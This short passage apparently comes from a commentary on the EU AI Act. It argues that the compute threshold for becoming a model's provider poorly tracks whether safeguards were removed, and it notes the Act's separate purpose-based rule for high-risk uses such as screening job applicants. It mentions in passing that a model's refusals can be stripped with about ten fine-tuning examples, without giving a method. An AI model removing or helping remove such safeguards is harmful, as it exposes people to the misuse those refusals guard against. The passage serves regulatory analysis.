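The threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor indicator of whether a model has lost its safeguards. Someone who removes a model's refusals with ten examples stays far below it and does not become the model's provider. The Act has a separate rule based on purpose. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system, however little training it did.
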